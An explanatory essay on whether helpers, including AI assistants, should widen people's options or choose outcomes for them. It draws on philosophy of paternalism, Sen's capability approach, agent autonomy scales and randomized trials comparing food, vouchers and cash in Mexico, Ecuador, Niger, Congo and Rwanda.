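# Should helpful AI expand people's options or hand them chosen outcomes?

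## Two ways to help and how to compare them

An aid agency that wants to help a poor household can deliver a sack of grain or give the household the money the grain would have cost. Designers of an AI assistant face a similar choice. When someone needs health insurance, the assistant can list four plans with their prices and gaps in coverage, or it can pick a plan and sign the person up. The money and the list of plans are option-giving help, which lets the person choose the result, while the grain and the completed sign-up are outcome-giving help, where the helper chooses it.

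The question is an old one in aid, where governments have handed out food since antiquity. Gadenne and Singhal (2024) note in *The Form of Transfers* that goods and vouchers remain the main form of social protection in much of the world, although economics textbooks have long favoured cash. The question became practical for AI only when software agents began to shop, write and use computers on a person's behalf.

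### Most help lies between the poles

An unconditional cash transfer is money given with no rules about how recipients spend it or what they must do to get it. An in-kind transfer is aid given as goods or services. A voucher, which people can spend only on certain goods or in certain shops, falls between the two. Gadenne and Singhal point out that a voucher works much like a sack of grain if its limits are very tight and much like cash if they are loose.

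AI assistants vary along a similar line. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces how engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present a more recent scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, with five levels defined by the role left to the user. They describe different ways the same agent, with the same tools, could handle a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

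When the user is an operator, they plan the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work, but the user can take over any part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work and asks what the user prefers; the user can pause it or ask for changes but may not be able to take over. When the user is an approver, the agent contacts them only when it needs approval for a risky step, and when the user is an observer, they can only watch.

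The agent's skill is the same throughout, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the user's role is a design decision and that even a very capable agent can consult its user before every action. Their scale measures how much the user takes part in the work, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the agent gives the user options or a chosen outcome. For example, an agent that works unsupervised for an hour and comes back with three flats to view has still given its user options.

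Shoppers seem to prefer the middle of the scale. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research that found people comfortable with advice from AI but mostly unready to give an agent control of their money. In a survey covered by *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026), one in ten people trusted an agent to complete a purchase without their approval.

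### Paternalism

The usual complaint against help that hands people chosen outcomes is that it is paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act is paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the person doing it believes it will do them good.

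By that test, much outcome-giving help is not paternalistic. A user who tells an assistant to book whichever flight it thinks best has consented. The sack of grain is harder to classify, because the household can do everything it could do before and now has grain as well. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with, yet the arrangement looks paternalistic to many people. Aid in kind raises the same difficulty, because the giver takes nothing away but withholds a freedom it could have given for the same money. Whether or not such aid counts as paternalism, the motive behind it is often paternalistic. *Transfers in Cash and In Kind*, a review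 by Currie and Gahvari, lists paternalism among economists' leading explanations for in-kind programmes, along with taxpayers caring about what the poor consume.

Dworkin also separates soft from hard paternalism, using John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist will hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and will let him go if he does. A hard paternalist may stop him even if he knows. Weak and strong paternalism differ over whose aims count. A weak paternalist interferes with the means people choose when those means will defeat their own ends, such as when a driver who wants to be safe forgets the seat belt. A strong paternalist will also overrule people's ends, for example by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet when she would rather feel the wind in her hair.

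Some help steers people while leaving every option open. An employer who enrols all staff in a pension but lets them opt out makes membership much more likely without forcing it on anyone. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called such measures nudges and the outlook behind them libertarian paternalism. Dworkin doubts that the word "paternalism" fits, since a nudge such as a warning label on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody's liberty.

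Help that gives people options can also be paternalistic. Some people would rather have the doctor, the pension fund or the assistant decide for them. An institution that makes them choose anyway, for their own good, overrides their wishes. Sunstein (2014) calls this "choice-requiring paternalism" in *Choosing Not to Choose*.

### Capability

Counting options is a poor way to measure someone's freedom. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offered a better measure in "Equality of What?" (1979) and later work. He uses the term "functionings" for what a person actually does or is, such as getting to work or being well fed. A person's capability is the set of valuable functionings they could realistically achieve, whether or not they choose to.

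The standard example is a bicycle, which gives most people a way to get about but doesn't help a person without legs travel, even if they like owning it. Legal permission can also give someone a formal freedom without the real one. Robeyns and Byskov, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), describe a woman who has the right to vote but has no car and lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station. A cash transfer in a district with no shops would leave its recipients in much the same position.

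Sen's idea also explains why measuring results alone is not enough. Someone fasting and someone starving may be equally undernourished, but the person fasting could eat. A trial that weighs children and counts meals records functionings, so it can miss a change in capability.

A helper can also widen capability by delivering an outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* gives the example of wiping out malaria in a region. The residents gain no new option and lose one, living with malaria. Sen still counts this as a gain in capability because the lives open to them are better. A tenth brand of washing powder, by contrast, adds an option but hardly any freedom. AI researchers face the same mismatch between the number of options and freedom when they try to measure a person's control over the future mathematically, which they call empowerment.

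London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI with the formula b = f(x; s, c). Here x is the person's resources, including information and any AI system they can get, c is their own characteristics, and s is the conditions of the surrounding society. The function f is how the person uses the resources, and b is the resulting functioning. For example, a two-storey house (part of x) is safe shelter for someone with strong legs (part of c) but becomes less safe as that person ages. The person's freedom is the set of all functionings they could reach by choosing different resources and different uses. On this account, an AI system assists someone only if it helps them advance plans that matter to them. London and Heidari add that a helper trying to assist can still end up in unjustified paternalism or domination if the deficit it repairs has nothing to do with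 those plans.

### The economist's baseline

The textbook case for cash takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a household has $100 and always spends 40% of its budget on food. Prices stay fixed, and the agency's food is as good as the shop's.

| Gift | Food | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $60 |
| $20 in cash | $48 | $72 |
| $20 of food | $48 | $72 |
| $90 in cash | $76 | $114 |
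| $90 of food, no resale | $90 | $100 |

The $20 food gift has the same effect as $20 in cash. The household wants $48 of food, so it receives $20 of it, buys the other $28 and has $72 left. Economists call such a gift inframarginal because the household would have had at least that much of the good anyway. The $90 gift is extramarginal. It leaves the household with $90 of food when it would have chosen $76 with cash, so it has $14 less for everything else. A food gift becomes extramarginal above about $67, the point at which it equals 40% of the household's total budget including the gift.

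If the household can resell $14 of food at full price, it is back at $76 and $114, and the distortion is gone. Resale is harder in practice because buyers are hard to find and selling aid may be illegal.

We can calculate the loss from this distortion if we assume the household would spend 40% of its budget on food whatever food cost. Economists call such preferences Cobb-Douglas (well-being rises with food to the power 0.4 times everything else to the power 0.6). The household would be as well off with about $88 in cash as with $90 of food, a loss of about $2. It would sell some of its surplus food only for more than about 74 cents on the dollar. If the gift were instead $90 of cooking oil, on which the household would spend 5% of its budget, it would be worth only about $21 in cash to the household. The damage from a restriction is small when it covers something people buy a lot of, and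 becomes large as the restriction narrows.

Large real programmes have mostly not constrained households' choices. Gadenne and Singhal report that the rice quotas of India's Public Distribution System were inframarginal (smaller than the amount a household would have consumed anyway) for 93% of households between 2003 and 2012, and that rice transfers in Indonesia were inframarginal for 97%. They caution that donated food is often worse than what people would have bought. Households also don't always treat food aid and money as interchangeable, as the arithmetic assumes they do. Recipients of the American food benefit SNAP spend far more of it on food than they would of an equal sum in cash, even when they would have spent more than the benefit on food anyway.

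In this model, cash can never leave a household worse off than goods of equal value. This follows from the assumptions that the household knows what it wants, makes no mistakes, chooses without spending time or effort, and affects nobody else.

### When either side can be wrong

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose the right choice is worth 100 to a person and a wrong one is worth nothing. A helper who decides for the person picks correctly with probability 0.6, so outcome-giving help is worth 60 on average. The person picks correctly with probability 0.8, but the time and worry of choosing reduce the value by 10. Option-giving help is therefore worth 80 minus 10, or 70, on average, which makes it the better kind of help in this example.

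Lower the person's probability to 0.65 and the sum is 65 minus 10, or 55, and the helper wins by 5. The person is still the better judge of the two. The advantage is just too small to pay for the trouble of choosing. In general, options win when

(person's probability − helper's probability) × value at stake > cost of choosing.

Sunstein reaches the same conclusion without numbers, writing that the case for active choosing depends largely on how burdensome decisions are and how much harm errors do.

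Whether to delegate a choice depends heavily on how much is at stake. If the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.6 but the right choice is worth only 20, the person's better judgment adds 4, while choosing for themselves still subtracts 10, so it makes sense to let someone else pick. If the right choice is worth 1,000, their judgment adds 200. This is a reason to delegate the choice of printer paper and keep the choice of surgeon, even if the helper is equally likely to be wrong about both.

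Knowledge is the variable that AI affects most. Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly on the ground that choosers know their own situation best. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) hopes for AI "Choice Engines" that correct for missing information and bias and leave people free to decide. *Brave New Nudge*, a reply from the Cosmos Institute, argues that the danger comes if these engines succeed, because a machine that knows better than the chooser undermines the old argument for leaving the choice alone. The illustration supports this. Even a person who never errs does no better than a helper who is right nine times in ten, because choosing still subtracts 10 from the person's result.

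But a helper who knows more can also share that knowledge. Good advice makes the person more likely to choose well and may make choosing easier, so the person can get much of the benefit of the helper's knowledge and still make the decision. For a well-informed assistant, then, the relevant comparison is between deciding and advising. Advice has a weakness too, because whoever draws up the list of options can slant it. Sunstein himself warns that self-interested firms could use Choice Engines to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct.

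The comparison also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If the person, who chooses correctly with probability 0.65, can notice a wrong choice and try once more, with the same odds and another 10 deducted, the value of option-giving help rises from 55 to about 74. That is better than a helper whose decision is final. But the value of a helper who also gets a second attempt rises from 60 to 84, so second chances favour giving options only when the person has them and the helper does not. Often only the person can try again. A household can spend next month's money differently, but a family that an agency has moved to another town cannot easily move back. The approver role in the five-level scale is one response, since the agent handles routine steps alone and stops for approval at the risky ones.

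Effects on other people can also change the answer. Households that choose for themselves may spend less on health and education than their neighbours would like, because part of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Cash can also hurt people who don't receive it. According to work that Gadenne and Singhal cite, a cash transfer raised food prices for everybody in remote villages in the Philippines. Similarly, an AI assistant that holds viewing slots at ten flats gives its user more choice and leaves less for every other tenant who is looking. A comparison that counts only the user's gains leaves out these bystanders, the people affected by an assistant that serves someone else.

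### Safer and more respectful

These calculations concern only how well things turn out. Whether help is respectful is a separate question, and philosophical objections to paternalism divide in the same way. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) distinguishes the practical argument that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the argument that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. Evidence about results can refute the practical argument but does not affect the argument from rights.

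Help can be safe or respectful without being both. A husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife makes her safer but doesn't treat her as someone entitled to decide. Letting the man cross the damaged bridge once he knows its condition respects him but may kill him. Help that gives people options can also be safe without being respectful. A company that forbids its assistant to recommend anything, for fear of lawsuits, keeps every option open but brushes off the user who asked for an answer.

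Whether an approach is "safer" depends on its worst case as well as its average. If a helper makes one decision for a thousand households and is right with probability 0.6, there is a 40% chance that all thousand get the wrong thing. If the households decide independently, each right with probability 0.65, they will make about 350 mistakes and almost never a thousand. The helper has the better average once choosing costs 10, but separate decisions are far less likely to leave every household with the wrong thing. This protection depends on the decisions being independent, so households lose it if they all follow the same bad advice.

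The two questions don't separate cleanly because, as Dworkin observes, a person's good may include being respected as an independent agent. If so, the value of having made the choice oneself belongs in the sum, and in the losing case above, 55 against 60, any value over 5 would reverse the verdict. Kantians would reject the whole procedure because they don't treat a right to decide as a quantity to weigh against others. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) resist it for AI on different grounds. They argue that an assistant should aim to follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it, rather than to satisfy a user's preferences. On that view, even an assistant that predicted a user's choice perfectly might not be entitled to make it.

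A randomized trial assigns people or villages to different kinds of help by chance. If the groups are large enough, researchers can attribute later differences between them to the help. Deaton and Cartwright (2017) stress in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* that a trial alone cannot show why the help worked or whether it would work for other people. Comparing average weights or incomes also cannot settle whether the help was respectful.

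## Food, vouchers or cash of the same value

The textbook arithmetic implies that food and cash of equal value should have the same effect on a household's diet unless the food is extramarginal and hard to resell. Over the past two decades, researchers in several countries have tested this by randomly assigning comparable households to receive food, vouchers or cash.

### Similar totals, different foods

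Mexico's Programa de Apoyo Alimentario gave poor rural households a monthly box of rice, vegetable oil, canned fish and other packaged food. At its launch, officials picked about 200 villages for an experiment. Poor households in some villages got the box, worth about 200 pesos (US$20), while those in other villages got cash and those in the rest got nothing. The box's shop price was higher than the cash payment, but Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, estimated that recipients valued the two about equally on average. That makes sense if households value surplus food at less than its shop price.

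The box held no more food in total than households would have bought anyway, and Cunha (2014), in *Testing Paternalism*, found that it did not distort their total food consumption. But households would have bought much less of some of its ten items. A World Bank policy note, *Cash or In-Kind Transfers* (2024), reports that mothers and children who got the food took in more vitamin C, iron and zinc, although Cunha describes the nutritional differences as small.

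The World Bank note also covers a follow-up by Avitabile, Cunha and Meilman Cohn, who looked at school tests four to ten years later. Compared with children from villages that got no aid, those from cash villages scored 0.14 to 0.19 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread), while those from food villages scored no worse. Both kinds of aid had increased child labour, which probably hurt learning, but the extra iron and zinc may have protected the children who got food. This is one programme and the explanation is a guess, but researchers who measured only household spending would have missed the difference.

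*Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) compared all three kinds of aid in seven towns in northern Ecuador. The United Nations' World Food Programme ran the scheme for Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians. It covered 80 neighbourhoods, and 2,087 households gave complete answers before and after. Each household in the scheme got aid worth $40 a month for six months, about a tenth of what it normally consumed.

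Cash recipients withdrew the money from an ATM. Voucher recipients could buy approved foods at a supermarket, including fruit, vegetables, meat, milk and eggs. The food parcel held 24 kilos of rice, 8 kilos of lentils, 4 litres of oil and 8 cans of sardines. Everyone had to attend monthly nutrition training, so even the cash was conditional. The trial cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the aid, whereas trials in Bangladesh varied the two independently.

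| Change compared with no aid | Food | Voucher | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of food eaten | +20% | +15% | +14% |
| Calories | +21% | +18% | +12% |
| Number of different foods in a week | +2.4 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Food Consumption Score | +12% | +16% | +11% |

The Food Consumption Score counts how many days a week a household eats each type of food and gives more weight to nutritious types. The differences in the value of food eaten could easily be due to chance. The calorie gap between food and cash is harder to explain by chance. So is the vouchers' higher score, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

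The contents of the parcel explain the calories. Before the programme, the median household ate about 2 kilos of beans, lentils and other pulses a month and hardly any fish. The parcel contained four times that weight in lentils, plus more than 3 kilos of sardines. This was more of these foods than households would have bought with the same money, even though $40 was less than most of them spent on food. Fewer than 1% of households that got food or vouchers said they had sold any, but those that got food stored 29% of their latest parcel for later. Vouchers covered a much wider range of food, and recipients used them to eat vegetables, eggs and milk more often.

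More calories are not always a benefit. Food raised intake by about 28% in households that had been eating less than 2,100 calories a day per adult, compared with 12% for cash. But food also raised intake by about 15% in households already above that level. Hidrobo and colleagues cite research from Mexico in which similar aid made women gain weight, and women who were already obese gained the most.

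Some of the cash also went to things a food survey doesn't count. Households that got cash borrowed about $52 less over six months than those that got no aid. A family may reasonably prefer less debt to more food, but a table of diets leaves out the debt and so makes cash look weaker.

### Where food did better

Niger is much poorer than Ecuador, and food had a clearer advantage there. In *The Impact of Cash and Food Transfers*, Hoddinott, Sandström and Upton (2014) studied a WFP programme in the Zinder region from April to September 2011. Its 52 worksites, covering 79 villages, were randomly assigned to pay in food or cash. For the first three months people worked on public projects for their aid, and for the next three about half of the households kept receiving it without working. The payments came to about $55 a month. The daily food ration for a family of seven was 3.5 kilos of grain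 and 0.72 kilos of pulses, plus oil and salt.

The researchers interviewed about 2,200 households in July, during the hungry season, and again after the harvest in October. In July, 51% of the food households had an acceptable diet by WFP's standard, compared with 34% of the cash households. Adjusted for other differences between households and villages, the gap was about 12 percentage points in July and 9 in October. Six per cent of cash households said in July that they had gone entire days without eating, compared with under 2% of food households. Every village in the comparison got aid, so the trial compares food with cash but doesn't measure how much either helped compared with no aid.

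Cash households had mostly bought grain. In July, 36% said they had bought more grain than usual at one time, compared with 7% of food households. This was reasonable, because grain prices in April were already as high as they normally get at the peak of the hungry season, and families could not know how much further they would rise. Food households received pulses and oil that they would probably not have bought, and they sold or exchanged only 5% of their food.

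Upton (2014) explains why extra food can make a household's diet more or less varied than cash would. A surplus of cheap grain makes it less varied because selling the grain takes effort, so the household eats it instead. A surplus of better food makes it more varied, as the pulses and oil did in Zinder.

In October's survey, the cash households had spent about 3,600 CFA francs over three months on farm wages, animal medicines and seeds, compared with 2,600 for food households. Hoddinott and colleagues could not follow them long enough to see whether this raised their incomes. A survey of what people ate in the past week is a poor test of a decision to buy seed, so it doesn't show that the cash households chose badly. The cash was also worth less than planned. Because food prices differed from the forecast, it would have bought only 85% to 98% of the ration, before the cost of getting to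 market.

Results from Yemen look more like Ecuador's. Leight and Gentilini (2025), in *Cash, Food, and Vouchers*, report that food raised calorie intake more and cash improved dietary variety more, with no meaningful difference in assets or investment. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI, 2013) compared trials in four countries and found that cash improved variety more in Ecuador, Uganda and Yemen, while food improved it more in Niger. Poverty is a plausible reason for Niger's result. Very poor households tend to spend more of any extra income on calories, so a gift of pulses and oil adds variety they would not have bought.

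### Resale and restrictions

A programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo gave displaced people either cash or vouchers worth about $130 in total. People found ways around the restrictions on the vouchers, which they could spend only at special fairs on set days. The second and third rounds covered only food, and the organisers left out some things that local markets sold, including meat, doughnuts and beer.

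*Comparing Cash and Voucher Transfers in a Humanitarian Context* (Aker 2016) found that, compared with cash, vouchers changed what people bought but made no difference to food consumption or other measures of well-being. Voucher households bought more of some staples, including salt, according to Leight and Gentilini. Cash recipients bought a wider range of things and also spent money on health care, school fees and debts, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. One reason well-being did not differ was that voucher households sold some of their purchases. The sample was only 474 people by J-PAL's count, so the study could have missed modest differences in well-being.

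Tighter restrictions can do harm. A programme in Pakistan gave families vouchers for fresh fruit, vegetables, milk and meat at particular shops. According to the World Bank note, the vouchers lowered children's average level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The shops may not have stocked enough variety, and there were anecdotal reports that shopkeepers overcharged. Ecuador's vouchers were also limited to an approved list, but the list covered most kinds of nutritious food and people could use the vouchers at large supermarkets.

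Indonesia switched from delivering food to giving vouchers and tested the change in a large experiment within its national programme. Leight and Gentilini report that poorer households received significantly more aid and the poverty rate fell. This was probably mainly because more of the aid reached the people who needed it. Wider choice probably mattered less, since the old rice rations had hardly constrained what people ate.

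### Prices and missing markets

Aid can also change the price of food for everyone in a village. Cash raises demand, so shopkeepers may charge more. Food deliveries also leave people with more to spend, but they meet some of the demand for free, so shops may charge less. In the Mexican experiment, Cunha and colleagues found that food deliveries lowered the price of the foods in the box by 3.7% compared with villages that got no aid, while cash had no detectable effect.

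Almost all of the difference came from the less developed villages, which were smaller, poorer or more remote and had few competing shops. There, cash raised overall food prices by about 1.5%, and the foods in the box were 5% cheaper in villages that got food than in villages that got cash. Cunha and colleagues estimate that lower prices added about 14% to the value of the aid for consumers in these villages, though the estimate is imprecise. The lower prices hurt families who sold food. In better connected villages, the effect on purchasing power was small.

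Food also protects recipients when prices rise for other reasons, because the agency pays the higher price. Recipients still get the same kilo of lentils, while $40 may buy less each month. An agency could raise cash payments along with prices, but Leight and Gentilini note that most programmes update them infrequently.

Cash is of little use if there is nothing to buy. J-PAL gives the example of a flood that destroys a market or cuts people off from it. We can learn little about these cases from the trials because researchers mostly ran them where markets worked. The Ecuador programme operated in towns with good food shops. In Niger, the organisers judged cash inappropriate for 13 villages because of their poor access to markets. Those villages got aid but were not part of the comparison.

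### Alcohol and tobacco

Leight and Gentilini, citing a 2017 study by Evans and Popova, report that cash generally has minimal effects on spending on alcohol and cigarettes, which economists call temptation goods. This is evidence against the common worry that people will waste cash on them. A small average effect does not rule out harm in particular families, but it gives agencies little reason to restrict all recipients.

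Food aid may not prevent this spending. A family that receives rice it would otherwise have bought can spend the savings on beer. In Ecuador, household spending on non-food items, a category that included tobacco, rose by 15% with food parcels, 13% with vouchers and 7% with cash. The differences could be due to chance, but nothing in them suggests that parcels or vouchers limited other purchases. Households given cash told Hidrobo and colleagues that they had spent 83% of their latest payment on food and only 6% on all other goods combined. People may understate what they spend on drink, so the comparison of total spending is better evidence.

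### What delivery costs

In Ecuador, transporting food, storing it and dividing it into household portions cost $11.46 for every $40 parcel. Delivering a voucher cost $3.27, mostly for staff who made agreements with supermarkets and paid them. Delivering cash cost $2.99, mainly for bank cards. These figures leave out costs that were the same for all three, such as training and choosing recipients.

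| Delivery cost per transfer | Value of transfer | Cash | Voucher | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador (Hidrobo and colleagues) | $40 | $2.99 | $3.27 | $11.46 |
| Niger (Hoddinott and colleagues) | about $55 | $4.00 | not tested | $12.91 |
| Yemen (*Cash or In-Kind Transfers*) | about $49 | $4.09 | not tested | $10.37 |

Recipients in Ecuador also spent time and money collecting their aid. Travelling and waiting took about 45 minutes for cash and about an hour and a half for food or vouchers. Many had to take a taxi home with heavy food parcels.

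WFP paid $46.76 for the food in each parcel, which would have cost recipients $40 locally. With delivery, each parcel cost $58.22, compared with $43.27 for a voucher and $42.99 for cash. For the price of 100 parcels, the agency could have made 135 cash payments.

Hidrobo and colleagues conclude that food was the least cost-effective choice for every outcome they measured. But their calculation includes only the cost of delivery, not the $40 of aid. If we add what WFP paid for the aid, each 1% increase in calories cost about $2.40 with vouchers, $2.80 with food and $3.60 with cash, so food was better value than cash. For dietary variety, vouchers were again the best value, and cash was still clearly better value than food.

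Accounts of the Congo trial differ on whether cash or vouchers cost less. Leight and Gentilini put vouchers at $11 per recipient and cash at $14. The World Bank note gives $14.35 for vouchers and a single $8 account-opening fee for cash. Aker herself concludes that cash was more cost-effective for both the agency and the recipients. Since the two had the same effect on well-being, cash must have cost less, and Leight and Gentilini probably swapped their two figures. Their figures also conflict with their own general finding that cash always costs less to deliver.

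Sending cash by phone can make it even cheaper to deliver. J-PAL reports that sending a dollar to a recipient's phone in Afghanistan cost 6.7 cents, compared with 17 cents for WFP to deliver it as physical cash. *Cash and In-Kind Transfers in Humanitarian Settings* (Jeong and Trako, 2022) reviewed 20 studies of aid in wars and disasters and found that mobile money was the cheapest method, followed by cash delivered by hand, vouchers and food. It also found that cash and in-kind aid were about equally effective on average.

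Leight and Gentilini reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies, mostly of small local projects. They find few meaningful differences between food and cash in their effects on consumption, food security, assets or diet. Differences can appear when aid provides more of a food than a household would choose to consume if given cash, but they shrink if people can sell what they don't want. Leight and Gentilini generally prefer cash because it is cheaper to deliver, an argument that does not require households to make better choices than the agency would. In the four programmes for which they give detailed costs, the total cost was about 15% to 20% lower with cash, so the same budget could reach roughly 18 to 25 more households for every 100 that would have received food.

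## A nutrition programme against cash of equal cost in Rwanda

Cash costs less to deliver than food, and the difference could be larger with training, which needs staff, transport and supervision. In *Cash versus Kind*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023) compared a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash that cost the donor the same amount.

### What the villages received

The programme was called Gikuriro, which means "well-growing child" in Kinyarwanda. The American aid agency USAID funded it, and the charity Catholic Relief Services ran it. Village nutrition schools taught families to grow leafy vegetables on tiny plots or in sacks. Farmer field schools, which took 41% of the budget, gave out seeds, poultry and small livestock. The programme also included savings groups and hygiene lessons.

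Gikuriro combines the two kinds of help. The donor chose the goal, but much of what households received was information and tools, which they could use or ignore. Among eligible households, 63% had nutrition training, 48% grew a vegetable garden and 33% received livestock. The trial therefore compares money for any purpose with help towards one purpose, a milder contrast than cash against a fixed ration.

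The study covered 248 villages in two districts. Poor households were eligible if they included a child under five or a pregnant or breastfeeding woman. Any household with a child on the government's list of malnourished children was also eligible. A computer assigned 74 villages to Gikuriro, 74 to no aid and 100 to cash from GiveDirectly, an American nonprofit that sends money to people's phones.

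McIntosh and Zeitlin could not know Gikuriro's exact cost until it was over, so they tested several amounts of cash. Households received about $41 in 22 of the cash villages, $84 in another 22 and $117 in another 22. In the remaining 34, they received about $532, the amount GiveDirectly expected to do the most good per dollar. Most got monthly instalments for a year, while others got a lump sum or could choose. GiveDirectly also hinted at how to use the cash by handing out a leaflet about child nutrition, but many households spent the money on other things.

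### Why equal cost is the fairer test

The trials of food and cash mostly matched the value of what people received, which is hard to do with training because it has no shop price. A household that joined every part of Gikuriro received training and supplies worth about $70, only $5 of it in goods, while USAID spent $142 per participating household. Matching the cash to the $70 would have ignored half the budget, whereas matching it to USAID's cost shows what the same money could have done if it had been handed to households.

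Under this method, the cost of cash also includes overheads. Sending $41 added about $25 in overheads, more than a third of the total cost, while sending $532 added about $35, so small transfers are a relatively inefficient way to give cash.

The researchers measured outcomes for all eligible households, including those that didn't take part, so they needed the average cost per eligible household. About 80% took part in Gikuriro, but roughly 40% of the programme's cost, such as the cost of running a hygiene class, stayed the same whether or not a given household turned up. The cost per eligible household was therefore $142 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about $124 with unrounded inputs. Cash cost nothing when a household didn't receive it, and the four cash amounts cost an average of $54, $96, $121 and $517 per eligible household.

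McIntosh and Zeitlin then fitted a straight line relating each outcome to the cost of the cash and used it to estimate the outcome at $124. The difference between that estimate and the result in the Gikuriro villages is the effect of choosing the programme over cash of equal cost. One of the actual amounts, $121, was so close to $124 that the estimate depended little on the line, and the main results held when they used curves or left out one of the amounts.

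However, the cost of the cash programme was partly hypothetical. Gikuriro ran in eight districts, so the researchers asked GiveDirectly to estimate its overheads for a programme of the same size, with 56,127 households. If GiveDirectly's estimate was too low, the comparison makes cash look more cost-effective than it is.

### What changed after a year

| Change compared with no aid | Gikuriro ($124) | Cash at the same cost | Cash costing $517 |
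|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | −11% | +8% | +30%* |
| Number of food groups eaten | +0.19 | +0.20 | +0.55* |
| Children's height for age (SD) | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Children's weight for age (SD) | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Savings | +109%* | −7% | +66% |
| Debt | +7% | −73%* | −34% |
| Productive assets | +2% | +30%* | +80%* |

Percentages are approximate. Asterisks mark effects that are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of outcomes tested.

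Neither the Gikuriro nutrition programme nor cash of the same cost detectably affected children's growth, anaemia or the variety of food that households ate. Gikuriro households consumed about 19% less, or $28 a month less, than they would have with the cash. More than half of that gap comes from an apparent fall in consumption in the Gikuriro villages, which could be due to chance. The evidence that households consumed more with cash than with the programme is therefore stronger than the evidence that this much cash raised consumption.

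The clearest differences were in how households managed their money. Gikuriro promoted saving, and its households had about $19 more in savings than they would have had with cash. Households given cash paid off debt and bought assets they could use to earn a living. The savings groups typically paid about 5% interest a year, while microfinance lenders charged an average of 22% and some informal lenders more than 60%. A family with a loan at 22% gains more by repaying it than by saving at 5%, so the recipients' own priorities look better than the programme's, at least for families in debt.

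Gikuriro started slowly, so households had typically had it for only eight or nine months when the researchers returned, compared with about a year for cash. McIntosh and Zeitlin doubt that the shorter time explains its poor results, because a similar programme in Kenya achieved most of its effect on growth in the first year. But the trial does not rule out a small benefit to children. The estimate for height slightly favoured Gikuriro over cash of equal cost, and the difference passed a lenient statistical test in three of seven versions of the analysis.

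### Choice or size?

The $517 transfer did better. Households ate from 12% more food groups, and children's height, weight and arm circumference improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Children in the villages without aid were about two standard deviations shorter than the international norm for their age, so the gain in height closed only about a twentieth of the gap. Fewer children died in the $517 villages (two of 1,200) than in the villages without aid (13 of 2,596). Neither the growth results nor the difference in deaths remains statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

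If those gains are real, they reflect the size of the transfer, because households given $41 were as free to choose how to spend it as those given $532, and their children did not measurably benefit. The trial also cannot show that a large transfer beats a large programme, because no village received a $517 version of Gikuriro. McIntosh and Zeitlin point to an effective nutrition programme in neighbouring Burundi that cost at least $676 per beneficiary.

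The large transfer was not clearly better value for improving children's height either. For every $100 spent, the estimated gain in height was 0.042 standard deviations with Gikuriro and 0.018 with the large transfer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large transfer cost $517 per household, enough to provide Gikuriro to four households.

The case for choice rests on the comparison at $124. Cash did no worse than Gikuriro on the measured child outcomes, and it left households with more consumption, less debt and more assets. Whether that is better depends on what one values, since choosing Gikuriro over cash means $28 less monthly consumption and $8 more debt, but $19 more in savings. McIntosh and Zeitlin argue that people show their own priorities when they spend money freely, so an agency with other goals should be able to explain why recipients would not reach the best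 result themselves.

The trial also tested choice more directly, by letting some households pick between a lump sum and monthly payments. In an earlier version of the paper, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2021) report that many wanted the monthly payments, but found no sign that people picked the schedule that would benefit them most. Choosing the schedule had little effect on results. People who reported problems with self-control did no better with the more restrictive options, monthly payments and Gikuriro.

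### The wider record

Many more trials have compared cash with no aid. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. They estimated both the average true effect and how much it varied between programmes. They found clear benefits for ten of thirteen outcomes, including consumption, income, food security, school enrolment and children's height. Estimates for the other three (children's weight, stunting and hours worked) were also favourable but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Their 2026 update covers 114 studies and reaches much the same conclusions.

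A lump sum of $100 raised monthly household consumption by about $2.50 and assets by about $22. At the median transfer, the share of people in the labour force rose by 3.4 percentage points, and work shifted from wage jobs to self-employment. This is strong evidence that cash does not make poor people idle.

Crosta and colleagues found that twice the money brought roughly twice the benefit. That fits Rwanda, where the effects of small transfers on children may have been too small to detect. The finding doesn't support the idea that cash works only above some threshold, although they caution that comparing whole programmes is a weak way to look for one. Their analysis also provides little evidence about choice, because it compares cash with little or no cash rather than with the best alternative use of the money.

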